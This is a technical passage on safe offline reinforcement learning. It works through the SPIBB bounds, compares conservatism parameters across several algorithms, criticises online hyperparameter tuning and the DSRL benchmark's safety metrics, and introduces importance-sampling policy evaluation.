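Let $V_{\max}$ be the largest possible size of a policy's expected return, $|S|$ the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true return of the SPIBB policy $\pi$ is no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\big).$$

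The term with the square root is the loss term. The bracket is the estimated improvement, where $\hat J$ is a policy's return in the estimated MDP.

The square root, which we can call $e$, bounds the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated next-state probabilities for every pair with at least $N_\wedge$ cases. It includes the factor $2^{|S|}$ because the bound has to hold for every set of next states, and the factor $|S||A|$ because it has to hold for every pair. With an error of this size at each step, the estimate of a policy's return is off by at most $2eV_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem has a 4 instead of a 2 because it compares two returns.

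Nobody can bound the errors for the uncertain pairs, so the proof does not estimate them separately. It treats a well-sampled action and any uncertain actions the baseline takes before the next well-sampled one as a single extended action. If the baseline generated the log, as the theorem assumes, the log contains direct evidence about the results of these extended actions. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, a known baseline policy and a known $V_{\max}$.

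The estimated improvement is unknown before training. Leaving it out and solving for the threshold gives

$$N_\wedge = \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

*More for Less* uses an example with 4 actions, $V_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.1$. With 100 states, the fraction is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 78.3, so their product, the threshold, is about 100 million transitions per state-action pair. Reaching it for all 400 pairs would require about 40 billion transitions.

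Accepting a higher risk of failure barely lowers the threshold, which is still 97 million at $\delta = 1$, where the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The tolerated loss $\zeta$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ matter much more. Halving $\zeta$ multiplies the threshold by 4, and raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 multiplies it by 25.

The same formula shows what the theorem guarantees at a threshold that people use. One value in the original experiments was $N_\wedge=20$. The following figures are arithmetic from the formula, not results that either paper reports. With 100 states and the other numbers as before, the loss term is

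$$80\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{20}\times 78.3}\approx 224.$$

Returns lie between $-1$ and 1, so neither a policy's loss nor the estimated improvement can exceed 2. $\zeta$ is therefore at least 222, which makes the bound vacuous. The error bound $e$ is already vacuous at 2.8, because the absolute differences between two probability distributions sum to at most 2. The loss term falls to 2 only when $N_\wedge$ reaches about 250,000.

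The researchers used this threshold on a smaller problem with 25 states, where the loss term is about 126. The baseline's return there was 0.4 and no return could be negative, so the largest possible loss was 0.4.

### What hand-set thresholds achieved

That problem was a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent travels between opposite corners and earns a reward of 1 on arrival. Each move goes in the intended direction three times in four and otherwise slips. The best possible policy has a return of 0.6. The researchers generated 100,000 logs for each of several log sizes, from 10 to 10,000 episodes, trained a policy on each log and calculated its true return. They averaged the worst 1 per cent of these returns to show how badly a method does when the log is misleading.

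Policies learned without conservatism beat the baseline on average, but the worst 1 per cent fell far below it, sometimes even with very large logs. A large log may still contain only one or two examples of the baseline's rarest actions. SPIBB avoided such failures, apart from slight losses at low thresholds with logs of 10 episodes. At $N_\wedge=20$ it was more conservative on small logs but still came close to the best policy on large ones.

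The threshold needed for safety changed with the conditions. When a random policy collected the logs, SPIBB was not completely safe with 20 or fewer episodes and a threshold of 10 or less. In randomly generated problems with 50 states and a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods stayed safe in the worst 1 per cent, but the relaxed variant became slightly unsafe at the lowest thresholds. With a poor baseline, learning without conservatism performed better on average and was safer, and SPIBB was too cautious on small logs.

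The researchers also trained neural networks to fly a simulated helicopter, a task with continuous states that the theorem doesn't cover. They replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar cases the log contained. With no threshold, the policies were worse than the baseline on average. Any threshold of 1 or more improved the average, but the worst 10 per cent of policies beat the baseline only at thresholds of 8 or more. In a preliminary test on a single log, training had appeared stable at thresholds of 4 or more, which suggests that one log can be a misleading guide to choosing the threshold.

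*More for Less* ran 1,000 repetitions for each log size on the grid and on two other problems, one with 376 states. In all three, the worst 1 per cent and worst 10 per cent of policies from unrestricted learning performed well below the baseline at several log sizes, and the SPIBB methods were more reliable. The paper states that it uses $N_\wedge$ as a hyperparameter because the values the theory requires are infeasible.

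These experiments measure how often a method fails over repeated draws of the log, which is also what a guarantee at level $\delta$ bounds. With 100,000 logs, the measurement is precise for a given simulated problem. It may not apply to a hospital, which doesn't know whether its decisions resemble the grid, the helicopter or neither. The experiments are a good reason to try SPIBB and to expect moderate thresholds to prevent many failures, but they don't provide a failure probability for the hospital's own policy.

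### A parameter with a narrow useful range

SPIBB is less sensitive to its threshold than RaMDP (reward-adjusted MDP) is to its parameter $\kappa$. RaMDP is an older method that subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ from the estimated reward of a pair with $n$ cases. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* tested RaMDP on the same grid. At $\kappa=0.002$ or less, it behaved almost exactly like learning without conservatism. At 0.004 or more, the agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had most data, instead of going to the goal. At 0.003, RaMDP's average return was among the best of all the methods, but its worst 1 per cent of policies still fell below the baseline on small logs.

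According to the paper, the theory behind RaMDP would set the coefficient at about 100 for this problem, more than 30,000 times the value that worked. RaMDP has a safety test that should return the baseline when the evidence for a new policy is too weak. The test rejected the new policy every time, so the researchers switched it off to have something to compare. They also found that a method based on high-confidence policy improvement worked best at a nominal confidence of only 10 per cent.

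The useful value of $\kappa$ also did not carry over to other problems. For the helicopter, the researchers tried eight values between 0.001 and 0.1, and all gave returns far below the baseline. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found that the best value was 0.05 on random problems similar to those described above and 2 on the Wet Chicken task. The best value changed by a factor of more than 600 between the grid and Wet Chicken. Part of this change comes from the size of the rewards, but someone with only a log would still have to find the new value.

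### Testing the guarantees at useful settings

In Wet Chicken, a task with 25 states and 5 actions, a person in a small boat earns more reward the closer they get to a waterfall, but has to start again after going over it. Scholl and colleagues first used a grid search to choose parameters for performance, then chose them again to make the guarantees meaningful. The table shows both choices for three methods.

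| Method | Parameter | Chosen for performance | Chosen for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | $N_\wedge$ | 7 | about 2 million |
| Corrected Soft-SPIBB | $\epsilon$ | 1 | 0.01 or less |
| DUIPI | $\xi$ | 0.5 | 2.33 |

For SPIBB, they tolerated a loss of 8, when the baseline's return was about 30 and a random policy's was 20.7. They calculated a threshold of 1,832,114, although the formula gives about 2.07 million with their stated $\delta$ of 0.05. At either threshold, SPIBB would copy the baseline unless the log had well over 10 million observations, so they left SPIBB out of the test.

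Soft-SPIBB replaces the threshold with a budget for change. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $e(s,a)$ shrinks as the number of cases grows. A policy can therefore move a lot of probability between common treatments but only a little towards a rare one. Scholl and colleagues showed that the original safety proof for this method rests on an assumption that often fails. The proof assumes that the average uncertainty at the next step is less than $1/\gamma$ times the present uncertainty, which at $\gamma=0.95$ allows growth of about 5 per cent.

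To see the failure, suppose an action with 100 cases in the log leads equally often to four states. Each state then has about 25 cases, and since uncertainty falls with the square root of the count, it doubles at the next step. In random problems, Scholl and colleagues found no discount factor above 0.6 at which the assumption held for every pair.

Their corrected version also requires the new policy's choices in each state to look at least as good as the baseline's, judged by the average returns that followed each action in the log. If the returns used for each average are independent, the loss is then at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of a return. In Wet Chicken, $G_{\max}$ is 40 after centring the returns on zero. The settings that performed best were $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=1$. With these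 settings, the bound on the loss is 800, although returns in this task can differ by at most 80, and the bound is guaranteed only with probability at least zero.

Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01 reduces the allowed loss to 8. The test used a baseline with a return of 29.5, so the guaranteed minimum was 21.5, barely better than acting at random. With a log of 5,000 steps, the worst 1 per cent of the policies averaged 29.6, almost the same as the baseline. With a million steps, they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an error bound that accounts for the variance in the returns. The best possible return was 43.1. Halving $\epsilon$ raised the guaranteed minimum to 25.5 but lowered the million-step averages to 30.9 and 33.2.

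DUIPI came closest to combining a strong guarantee with a good policy. It estimates the standard deviation of each action value and subtracts $\xi$ times that amount. With 500,000 steps, the worst 1 per cent of its policies averaged 37.7 and its average lower bound was 37.2. But this bound is approximate because it assumes normally distributed errors in the values and ignores correlations between them. Under the same normal assumption, the setting chosen for performance, $\xi=0.5$, corresponds to a confidence of only about 69 per cent. DUIPI also needed a lot of data. With 50,000 steps or fewer, it only reproduced the baseline's usual choices without its random deviations.

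All these bounds held in every one of the 10,000 runs, so the true failure rate on this task was very likely below 0.03 per cent, while the settings allowed 1 per cent. The bounds are therefore looser than they need to be for Wet Chicken, but that doesn't make it safe to relax them by the same amount for a new problem.

### Tighter bounds

Better proofs can remove some of the looseness. The standard formula contains $2^{|S|}$ because an action might lead to any state. *More for Less* removes this factor by describing each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a treatment leads to recovery, no change or decline with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first question is whether the patient recovers, which has probability 0.5. If not, the second is whether the condition stays the same, which has probability 0.6. Multiplying the 0.5 chance of not recovering by 0.6 gives the original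 0.3 chance of no change.

Each question has two possible answers, so the error bound no longer grows with the number of possible next states. The conversion does add artificial states, up to about $|S|^2|A|$ in total, but their number appears only inside the logarithm:

$$N_\wedge = \frac{32V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}.$$

The conversion takes place only in the proof. The user runs ordinary SPIBB on the original log and applies the new formula.

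In the example with 100 states, this two-successor bound lowers the threshold from about 100 million to about 21 million. The reduction is greater for larger problems, and with 1,000 states the threshold falls from about 900 million to about 27 million. Another method starts from a uniform prior over the probability of each answer and uses the beta distribution to calculate how far the true value could plausibly be from the estimate. For 100 states, a normal approximation puts this method's threshold at about 16 million. According to the paper, even small problems need over 10 million samples per pair.

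Reducing the bound's dependence on the number of states can't close the gap alone, because the fraction in front of the logarithm is already 1.28 million in this example. That fraction is large because a small error at every step can build up over a long horizon. The proof in the original SPIBB paper may also be loose here. It includes a factor of 2 that the researchers suspect is unnecessary but couldn't remove. Removing it would halve the loss term and cut the threshold to a quarter, but the threshold for the two-successor bound would still be about 5 million.

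The 2023 experiments tested the new bounds indirectly. The researchers picked the starting threshold for standard SPIBB by guesswork, calculated the resulting $\zeta$, and found the lower thresholds that gave the same $\zeta$ under the new formulas. On the grid, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with logs about half as large, so lower thresholds can speed up learning on these problems without making it unreliable.

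Matching two bounds also proves little when both are vacuous. With $\delta=0.1$, the two-successor formula lowers a threshold of 20 on the grid to 11 and leaves the loss term at 126. The beta formula's loss term never exceeds 80, so matching 126 would allow a threshold of zero, which removes all the caution.

Known structure in a problem can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) cites 2025 work by Engelen, Pérez and Suilen that uses parametric structure, meaning known relations between the probabilities of different transitions. For example, if the chance of slipping is the same in every square of a grid, an algorithm can estimate it from the combined data from all squares. A hospital would need good reasons to assume that patients in different health states share a probability.

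### A shield whose width follows from the data

SPIBB's guarantee is relative to the baseline, so it offers little protection if the baseline is dangerous. Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, a rule that removes actions too likely to lead to harm. The user lists the unsafe states and the target states, and the shield uses the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state.

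The method calculates an interval for the probability of each transition. For a pair with $n$ cases, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the total failure probability divided by the number of possible transitions. It then finds the probability of success in the worst MDP that fits all the intervals, assuming the safest possible choices after the present action. The shield allows the action only if this probability is above $1-\theta$. SPIBB runs with the remaining actions, using a baseline from which the shield has removed the forbidden ones.

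The width of the intervals follows from the counts and the chosen $\delta$, so it needs no tuning. With 1,000 possible transitions and a total failure probability of 0.1, $\eta$ is 0.22 after 100 cases and 0.022 after 10,000. But the shield works alongside SPIBB's threshold, which the researchers still set by hand at 3 or 7. With a threshold of 3, SPIBB may move an action's probability away from the baseline when the log contains that action only four times, even though $\eta$ is then 1.11 and the intervals contain almost no information.

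The risk limit $\theta$ should express how much danger the user accepts, but in the experiments it also compensated for wide intervals. The researchers chose values that worked well with small logs (0.2 in three tasks and 0.01 in a simplified Pacman game) and kept them for all log sizes. As the logs grew, the intervals narrowed and the shield allowed more actions, which made the shielded baseline perform worse in some tasks.

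The limit also applies to each decision separately, regardless of the risks already taken. A policy could take a 10 per cent risk ten times, each time within the limit of 0.2, and the overall probability of harm would be 65 per cent. The guarantee also requires the user to know which transitions are possible, and every state must have at least one action that satisfies the limit. If a state has no such action, the method allows the actions that come closest to satisfying the limit, and the guarantee no longer holds.

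The shield improved results over 1,000 runs per task, especially with small logs. In Pacman, which had about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded policies did better than the average unshielded policy at every log size. In a frozen-lake crossing task, shielded policies almost never had a negative return, which would have meant falling through the ice. In the random problems, however, their returns started slightly below zero, so some still reached unsafe states.

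### Pessimistic value iteration and MOPO

In pessimistic value iteration, the theorem leaves the size of the penalty partly open. Jin and colleagues derive a valid penalty for problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features. They multiply a measure of how thinly the log covers each state and action by

$$\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\xi)},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $K$ the number of episodes and $\xi$ the failure probability. The theorem holds for some constant $c$ but doesn't give its value.

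Suppose there are ten state-action pairs, each with its own feature, 20 steps with rewards up to 1, 1,000 episodes and a $\xi$ of 0.1. Then $\beta$ is about $780c$, and the penalty for a pair that appears $n$ times in the data is about $780c/\sqrt n$. Total reward cannot exceed 20, so the penalty exceeds the whole range of possible values until $n$ reaches about $1{,}500c^2$, which is 15 if $c$ is 0.1 and 150,000 if $c$ is 10. Someone who chooses $c$ by trial and error is again setting the penalty by hand, and the guarantee applies only if the chosen $c$ is large enough.

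Even the right constant doesn't help if the linear model is wrong, because the penalty keeps shrinking as data accumulate while the model's error remains. The theorem still holds when the data have poor coverage, but its guarantee may be vacuous.

With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, MOPO's theorem sets $\lambda$ at 99, but only if the error estimate $u$ is never smaller than the actual error. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for the networks' own uncertainty estimates. All the networks learn from the same log, so they may agree on a wrong prediction.

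If $u$ is 0.01 where the true error is 0.5, $\lambda$ would have to be about 5,000 to compensate, and the algorithm would then penalise accurate predictions heavily too. Where $u$ is zero and the error is not, no value of $\lambda$ is large enough. The theorem is a good reason to penalise uncertain predictions, but it doesn't determine which $\lambda$ to use with the uncertainty estimates that real networks produce.

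## Tuning by running policies in the real environment

Theorems rarely give a usable value for a conservatism parameter, so researchers usually choose one by experiment. They train a policy at each of several settings, run all the policies in a simulator, and publish the best setting's score from that same simulator. Although training uses only logged data, choosing the setting this way requires new interaction with the environment.

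### How common the practice is

Most papers on offline reinforcement learning tune this way, according to Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* In their example, CQL's developers built it on online algorithms whose settings already suited the same simulated tasks, then chose the step size, which controls how far each update changes the networks, by running the trained policies in the simulator. Some later algorithms have fewer hyperparameters or tolerate a wrong value for one of them, but Liu and colleagues point out that the developers still tuned the rest in the environment.

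In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) describe this testing as extensive and undocumented, and argue that published scores therefore reflect tuning effort as well as algorithm quality. They also object to papers that propose different hyperparameter values for each task, since this amounts to proposing a different method each time. They define a method as an algorithm plus one range for each hyperparameter, fixed across all datasets. The range can still be wide. For ReBRAC, a successor to TD3+BC, they search imitation weights from 0.0005 to 1.

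Researchers still openly tune conservatism separately for each task. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controls conservatism by limiting the size of the policy's actions. It tunes this limit for each task and lists the values, following the procedure of the earlier work from which it takes its baseline scores.

Knowledge of the environment can also enter through the rule for ending an episode. The code for MOPO and several related algorithms takes this rule from the test environment instead of learning it from the log. For a walking robot, the rule might state exactly what counts as a fall. Jackson and colleagues kept the rule so that their results would be comparable, but they call such access unrealistic.

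### RAMBO with and without online tuning

An algorithm from 2022 shows what happens when researchers give up this access. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, train a policy in a learned model of the environment while changing the model to make the policy do worse. The model minimises

$$\lambda V^\pi - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \hat T(s',r\mid s,a)\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the policy's value in the model and $\hat T$ is the probability that the model gives to the logged outcome. The second term keeps the model accurate on the log, so the first mainly lowers the value of actions outside it. The conservatism parameter is $\lambda$. A theorem covers the worst model within a fixed distance of the data, but the working algorithm uses a hand-set $\lambda$ instead of that distance.

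The researchers tried three settings on each dataset. Two had $\lambda = 0.0003$, with simulated episodes of either two or five steps, and the third had $\lambda = 0$ and five steps. They trained five policies per setting and reported the setting with the best average score. Each policy was scored over 100 test episodes, so choosing a setting for one dataset took 1,500 episodes, and the published score comes from only 500 of them. Tuning on all 18 datasets took 27,000 episodes.

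For a second version, called RAMBO-OFF, they chose among the same three settings without looking at the scores. They picked the setting with the lowest value of

$$Q_{\text{avg}} + Q_{\text{var}},$$

where $Q_{\text{avg}}$ is the average action value at the end of training and $Q_{\text{var}}$ is the variance of that average over the last 100 iterations. The idea is that good training produces low, stable values. The rule has no guarantee, and because a variance has squared units, multiplying all the rewards by ten could change its choice.

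The table compares the two versions on 12 datasets from simulated running, hopping and walking robots (MuJoCo) and six from a simulated robot navigating a maze (AntMaze). Each dataset contributes a score on the usual scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert). The last row adds up the published results for using the same setting, five steps with $\lambda = 0.0003$, on every dataset.

| Choice of setting | MuJoCo total | AntMaze total |
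|---|---|---|
| Best of three by test score | 826.2 | 67.0 |
| Offline rule | 785.5 | 37.8 |
| One setting for all datasets | 740.1 | 35.0 |

On the MuJoCo datasets, choosing settings without test scores lowered performance by about 5 per cent, roughly the standard deviation between runs. The offline rule found the best setting on six of the 12 datasets. It was good at avoiding settings that failed badly. On one walking dataset, $Q_{\text{avg}} + Q_{\text{var}}$ was about 23 million for a setting that scored 6.7 and 259 for the setting that scored 85.0, which the rule chose. It was less good at ranking settings that all trained normally, and on one running dataset it chose a setting that scored 78.1 over one that scored 93.7. In AntMaze, the total score was 44 per cent lower with the offline rule than with online tuning, but even online tuning averaged only 11 points per maze.

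These results can also be used to check whether picking the best of three inflated the published scores. The researchers trained five new policies for each setting that the offline rule chose. On the six MuJoCo datasets where both versions used the same setting, the original scores total 512.9 and the new ones 519.0. These totals show no sign of inflation, probably because each setting had 500 test episodes and the differences between settings were often large.

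However, RAMBO-OFF wasn't fully offline. Rigter and colleagues included $\lambda = 0$ because it had worked well on some datasets, and for most of the mazes they changed how the algorithm generates simulated episodes because this improved performance. A hospital with only logged data would have to find its own three candidates before applying the rule.

### Counting the policies tested

A score is easier to interpret if readers know how many policies the developers tested to get it. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, call this number the online evaluation budget. If a developer picks $b$ of the trained policies at random, tests them and keeps the best, the expected result is

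$$\theta_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_1,\dots,V_b)\big],$$

where $V_i$ is the measured performance of the $i$th policy picked. One round of tuning provides enough data to estimate this for every budget. Suppose three settings score 60, 70 and 90. With a budget of one, the expected score is 73. With a budget of two, the best scores in the three possible pairs are 70, 90 and 90, which average 83. Testing all three gives 90, the figure that a paper would normally publish.

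Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the calculation to published results for a simulated hopping robot. The table shows three of the algorithms, including behaviour cloning, which ignores reward.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Budget of 8 | Budget of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | – |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
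| MOPO | 30 | 11 | 24 | 46 | 78 |

The usual report would give scores of 2,832 for CQL and 2,179 for behaviour cloning, a 30 per cent lead for CQL. But a developer who could test only one policy would expect about the same score from either method, and CQL pulled ahead only when the budget allowed more than four policies to be tested. MOPO failed at every budget, so more tuning would not have changed its ranking.

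The comparison is uneven because behaviour cloning had three settings and CQL had 30. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore ran experiments with equal numbers of settings on tasks in energy management, share trading and industrial control. Behaviour cloning was again competitive with CQL and TD3+BC when only a few policies could be tried in the real environment. The result bears on conservatism because behaviour cloning, which imitates the data, is its extreme form. An algorithm whose best setting beats behaviour cloning may do no better with a typical setting, and a hospital that can't run trials can't tell which kind of setting it has chosen.

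The budget counts policies, not episodes, so it understates the interaction involved. In the new experiments, each policy's score was an average over 100 episodes. The budget also doesn't account for failures. A set of 30 policies can have the same best score whether the other 29 are harmless and mediocre or dangerous. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge this, and say that a measure based on maximum performance has limited use where risk matters.

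### Choosing from single episodes

Jackson and colleagues count episodes instead. They first train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from a method's fixed range, and record each policy's returns over many test episodes. They then simulate a developer who has eight of the 20 policies and a limited number of tests. Each test draws one episode's return from those recorded. When the tests run out, the developer selects the policy that looks best, and the researchers record its true average return. They repeat this 500 times for each algorithm and plot the average result against the number of tests.

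An upper-confidence-bound bandit chooses which policy to test next by adding a bonus to each policy's average return so far, with a larger bonus for policies that have had fewer tests. The bonus is useful for finding a good policy quickly, but it also means tuning favors the uncertain policies that offline training was designed to avoid.

Across nine datasets, the algorithms' rankings depended on both the dataset and the number of tests. ReBRAC ranked first for at least one number of tests on five datasets, and IQL, which learns values only from logged actions, did so on four. On the datasets that didn't involve locomotion (running, hopping or walking), the model-based algorithms MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth out of ten or beat behaviour cloning, whatever the number of tests. Their original papers had tested them only on locomotion tasks, which suggests that their hyperparameter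 ranges had been fitted to those tasks.

More tests sometimes led to a worse choice. For ReBRAC on a hopping dataset, several policies had a mediocre average score but a higher maximum than the consistently good ones. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. Suppose one policy always scores 90, and seven others score 100 in 30 per cent of episodes and 50 in the rest, for an average of 65. If the developer tests the steady policy and one of the others once each, the worse policy scores higher 30 per cent of the time. If the developer tests all eight once each, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of the seven scores 100, and the developer then picks a policy that usually scores 50. Further tests of the same policies correct the mistake, but they mean running unreliable policies for more episodes.

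### Cost compliance on a safety benchmark

Researchers who study offline learning with a cost budget mostly compare their algorithms on Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), a collection of logs for 38 simulated tasks in robot navigation, movement and driving. They measure safety as a policy's average cost divided by the budget, and count a policy as safe if the result is at most 1. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses eight of the tasks, and *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses all 38. Both train three policies per configuration and test each for 20 episodes.

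The benchmark sets the cost budgets, so nobody tunes those, but the way other hyperparameters are chosen varies more. *DexDICE* (2026), which presents a method that learns by imitating two kinds of expert, keeps one hyperparameter at 0.01 for every task in most of its experiments. In its comparison with other offline safety algorithms on all 38 tasks, however, it reports the best of six values for each task, from 0.001 to 0.2. If every value had the five training runs that the paper averages over, this comparison required 1,140 trained policies. The results with the shared value are the better guide to what a user with a new log could expect, because that user wouldn't know which of the six values was best.

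Measured costs can also decide which result a paper reports. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the highest return among the safe agents or, if none is safe, the return of the agent that exceeds the budget least. This rule requires each agent's cost in the simulator, and a hospital would have to run the agents, including any unsafe ones, to measure those costs.

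The same paper describes an adjustment to the budget that rests on an assumption about the data. The benchmark counts costs equally throughout an episode, while the algorithm discounts later ones. To convert one into the other, the researchers assume that cost is constant over time, as the benchmark itself does. For an episode of $T$ steps and a budget $\kappa$, this gives

$$\kappa_\gamma = \kappa\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}.$$

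With a budget of 20 over 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted budget is 2. A policy that incurs one unit of cost in each of the last 40 steps has a discounted cost of only about 0.002, although its real cost is twice the budget. This violation would show up in test episodes but not in the training objective.

Averaging weakens the safety label further. Suppose three training runs produce policies with normalised costs of 0.4, 0.5 and 1.8. Their average is 0.9, so the method counts as safe, but a user who deploys one of the three at random has a one in three chance of exceeding the budget by 80 per cent. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision* also averages over three cost budgets in its main results. Costs of 12, 16 and 20 under budgets of 10, 20 and 40 would average 0.83 after normalisation, even though the first exceeds its budget.

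*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes its results as empirical safety under the benchmark's protocol, because the protocol limits average cost and doesn't check whether each state is safe. The results come from three training runs, so even if all three policies had kept within the budget, a failure rate as high as 63 per cent would be consistent with the evidence at the 95 per cent level. The benchmark also supplies one fixed log per task, so the runs don't show how often the method would fail on a fresh log, which is what a guarantee at level $\delta$ concerns.

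### What online tuning does to a reliability claim

A failed trial in a simulator wastes only computing time, but in a hospital each trial would be a real patient's treatment. Suppose a developer tests six policies on 60 patients each, and the policies give an average of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 excessive doses per stay. A budget of 0.10 per stay allows 36 excessive doses across all 360 patients, but the expected number during tuning is about 74. The developer would then report one of the policies that kept within the budget. The report would be accurate about that policy, but patients would already have received excessive doses from the others.

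Choosing the best result can also make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose all six policies actually give 0.12 excessive doses per stay, and the count in each test follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. Each policy then has a 42 per cent chance of staying within the budget over 60 patients, and the chance that at least one of the six does so is 96 per cent. RAMBO's scores held up on new runs because the differences between settings were large and the tests were long. Estimates of rare harm from a few dozen episodes are much noisier, and any valid claim that a policy is safe has to account for the number of policies compared.

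A fresh test of the chosen policy would remove this error, but it would not undo the earlier harm or show that the same procedure works without the simulator. A paper that reports low costs after online tuning shows that a safe setting exists for its task, but users of an offline algorithm also need to know how to find that setting.

### When online tuning is reasonable

Online tuning suits some other uses of benchmarks. A researcher who wants to know whether a new form of penalty can ever beat an old one may reasonably compare both at their best settings, provided both have had the same amount of tuning. If the new penalty loses even then, there is little reason to study how to tune it. Jackson and colleagues treat this as the result with unlimited testing, and ask researchers to report results with less testing too.

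Tuning on one set of tasks can also produce a default for others. In some benchmarks, developers choose a setting on practice tasks and then test only one policy on the target task. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use one value of their conservatism parameter $\beta$ for all their test environments. Their method trains two value functions and subtracts $\beta$ times half the difference between them from their average. At $\beta = 1$, the value they use, the result is the smaller of the two estimates. This default means the same thing whatever the units of reward, so it is more likely to transfer than a penalty such as RaMDP's, whose best value varied widely between tasks. But the method is an addition to algorithms such as TD3+BC, which have their own conservatism parameters.

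Some deployments allow a few trials. An engineer can test a warehouse robot in an empty room with a hand on the stop button, and a hospital can have doctors approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it. Requiring approval limits harm, but when a doctor overrules the policy, no one sees how its recommendation would have affected the patient. Jackson and colleagues separate selection before deployment, where the developer tests a set of policies and then fixes one, from selection after deployment, where the tests are part of real use. They distinguish both from deploying a single policy untested and from continuing to train it on new data. Others can judge the result fairly if the developer states which of these applies and how many episodes it involves.

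Small trials are better at exposing bad policies than at proving good ones safe. If a policy causes serious harm in half of all episodes, a trial of five supervised episodes has a 97 per cent chance of revealing it. But a trial of 20 episodes without harm is still consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with harm in about one episode in seven.

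## Choosing a setting by estimating each policy's value from logs

A hospital that can't test policies on patients can train one policy for each setting, estimate each policy's expected return from logged data, and keep the policy with the highest estimate. Estimating one policy's return from another policy's data is called off-policy evaluation (OPE). Choosing among trained policies using only logged data is called offline policy selection (OPS).

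Choosing between policies requires less accuracy than estimating their values, because the best policy still ranks first if every estimate is too high by the same amount. But errors tend to be largest for policies that depart furthest from the data, and a conservatism parameter controls how far they depart. In the earlier two-action example, a low penalty $k$ gives every patient B and a higher one gives every patient A. If the hospital estimates each policy's value from the same averages, it gets 0.70 for B and 0.50 for A and picks a low $k$, which removes the caution the penalty was supposed to add. Holding out half the log for the estimates avoids using the same lucky cases twice, but the estimate for B then rests on only about two of the four patients who received it.

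### Four kinds of estimate

Importance sampling gives more weight to logged episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. For $n$ episodes of $H$ steps, the estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_{i,t}, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

If the hospital knows the physicians' probabilities, and the physicians sometimes take each action that the new policy would take, the estimate is right on average over many logs. Its main weakness is that each stay's weight is a product over all its decisions. Suppose physicians choose between treatments A and B with equal probability at each decision, and a candidate policy always gives A. Each decision for A doubles the weight, and a single decision for B makes it zero. The table shows the result for 10,000 hospital stays.

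| Decisions per stay | Weight of a stay with only A | Expected number of such stays | Effective sample size for a 90 per cent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 6,098 |
| 5 | 32 | 313 | 843 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 71 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

With 20 decisions, there is a 99 per cent chance that no stay in the log matches the policy, and the estimate is then zero. If one does match, the estimate is about 105 times that patient's outcome, even when no outcome can exceed 1. The hospital would nearly always reject this policy, however good it is, and would occasionally choose it because of one patient.

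The last column describes a milder candidate that gives A 90 per cent of the time. The effective sample size, $n\,\bar w^2/\overline{w^2}$, is roughly the number of stays under the new policy that would give an equally precise estimate. The table uses the long-run averages of $w$ and $w^2$. A candidate that gives A only 55 per cent of the time still has an effective sample size of about 8,200 at 20 decisions. Importance sampling can therefore evaluate the most conservative candidates well, but not the others.

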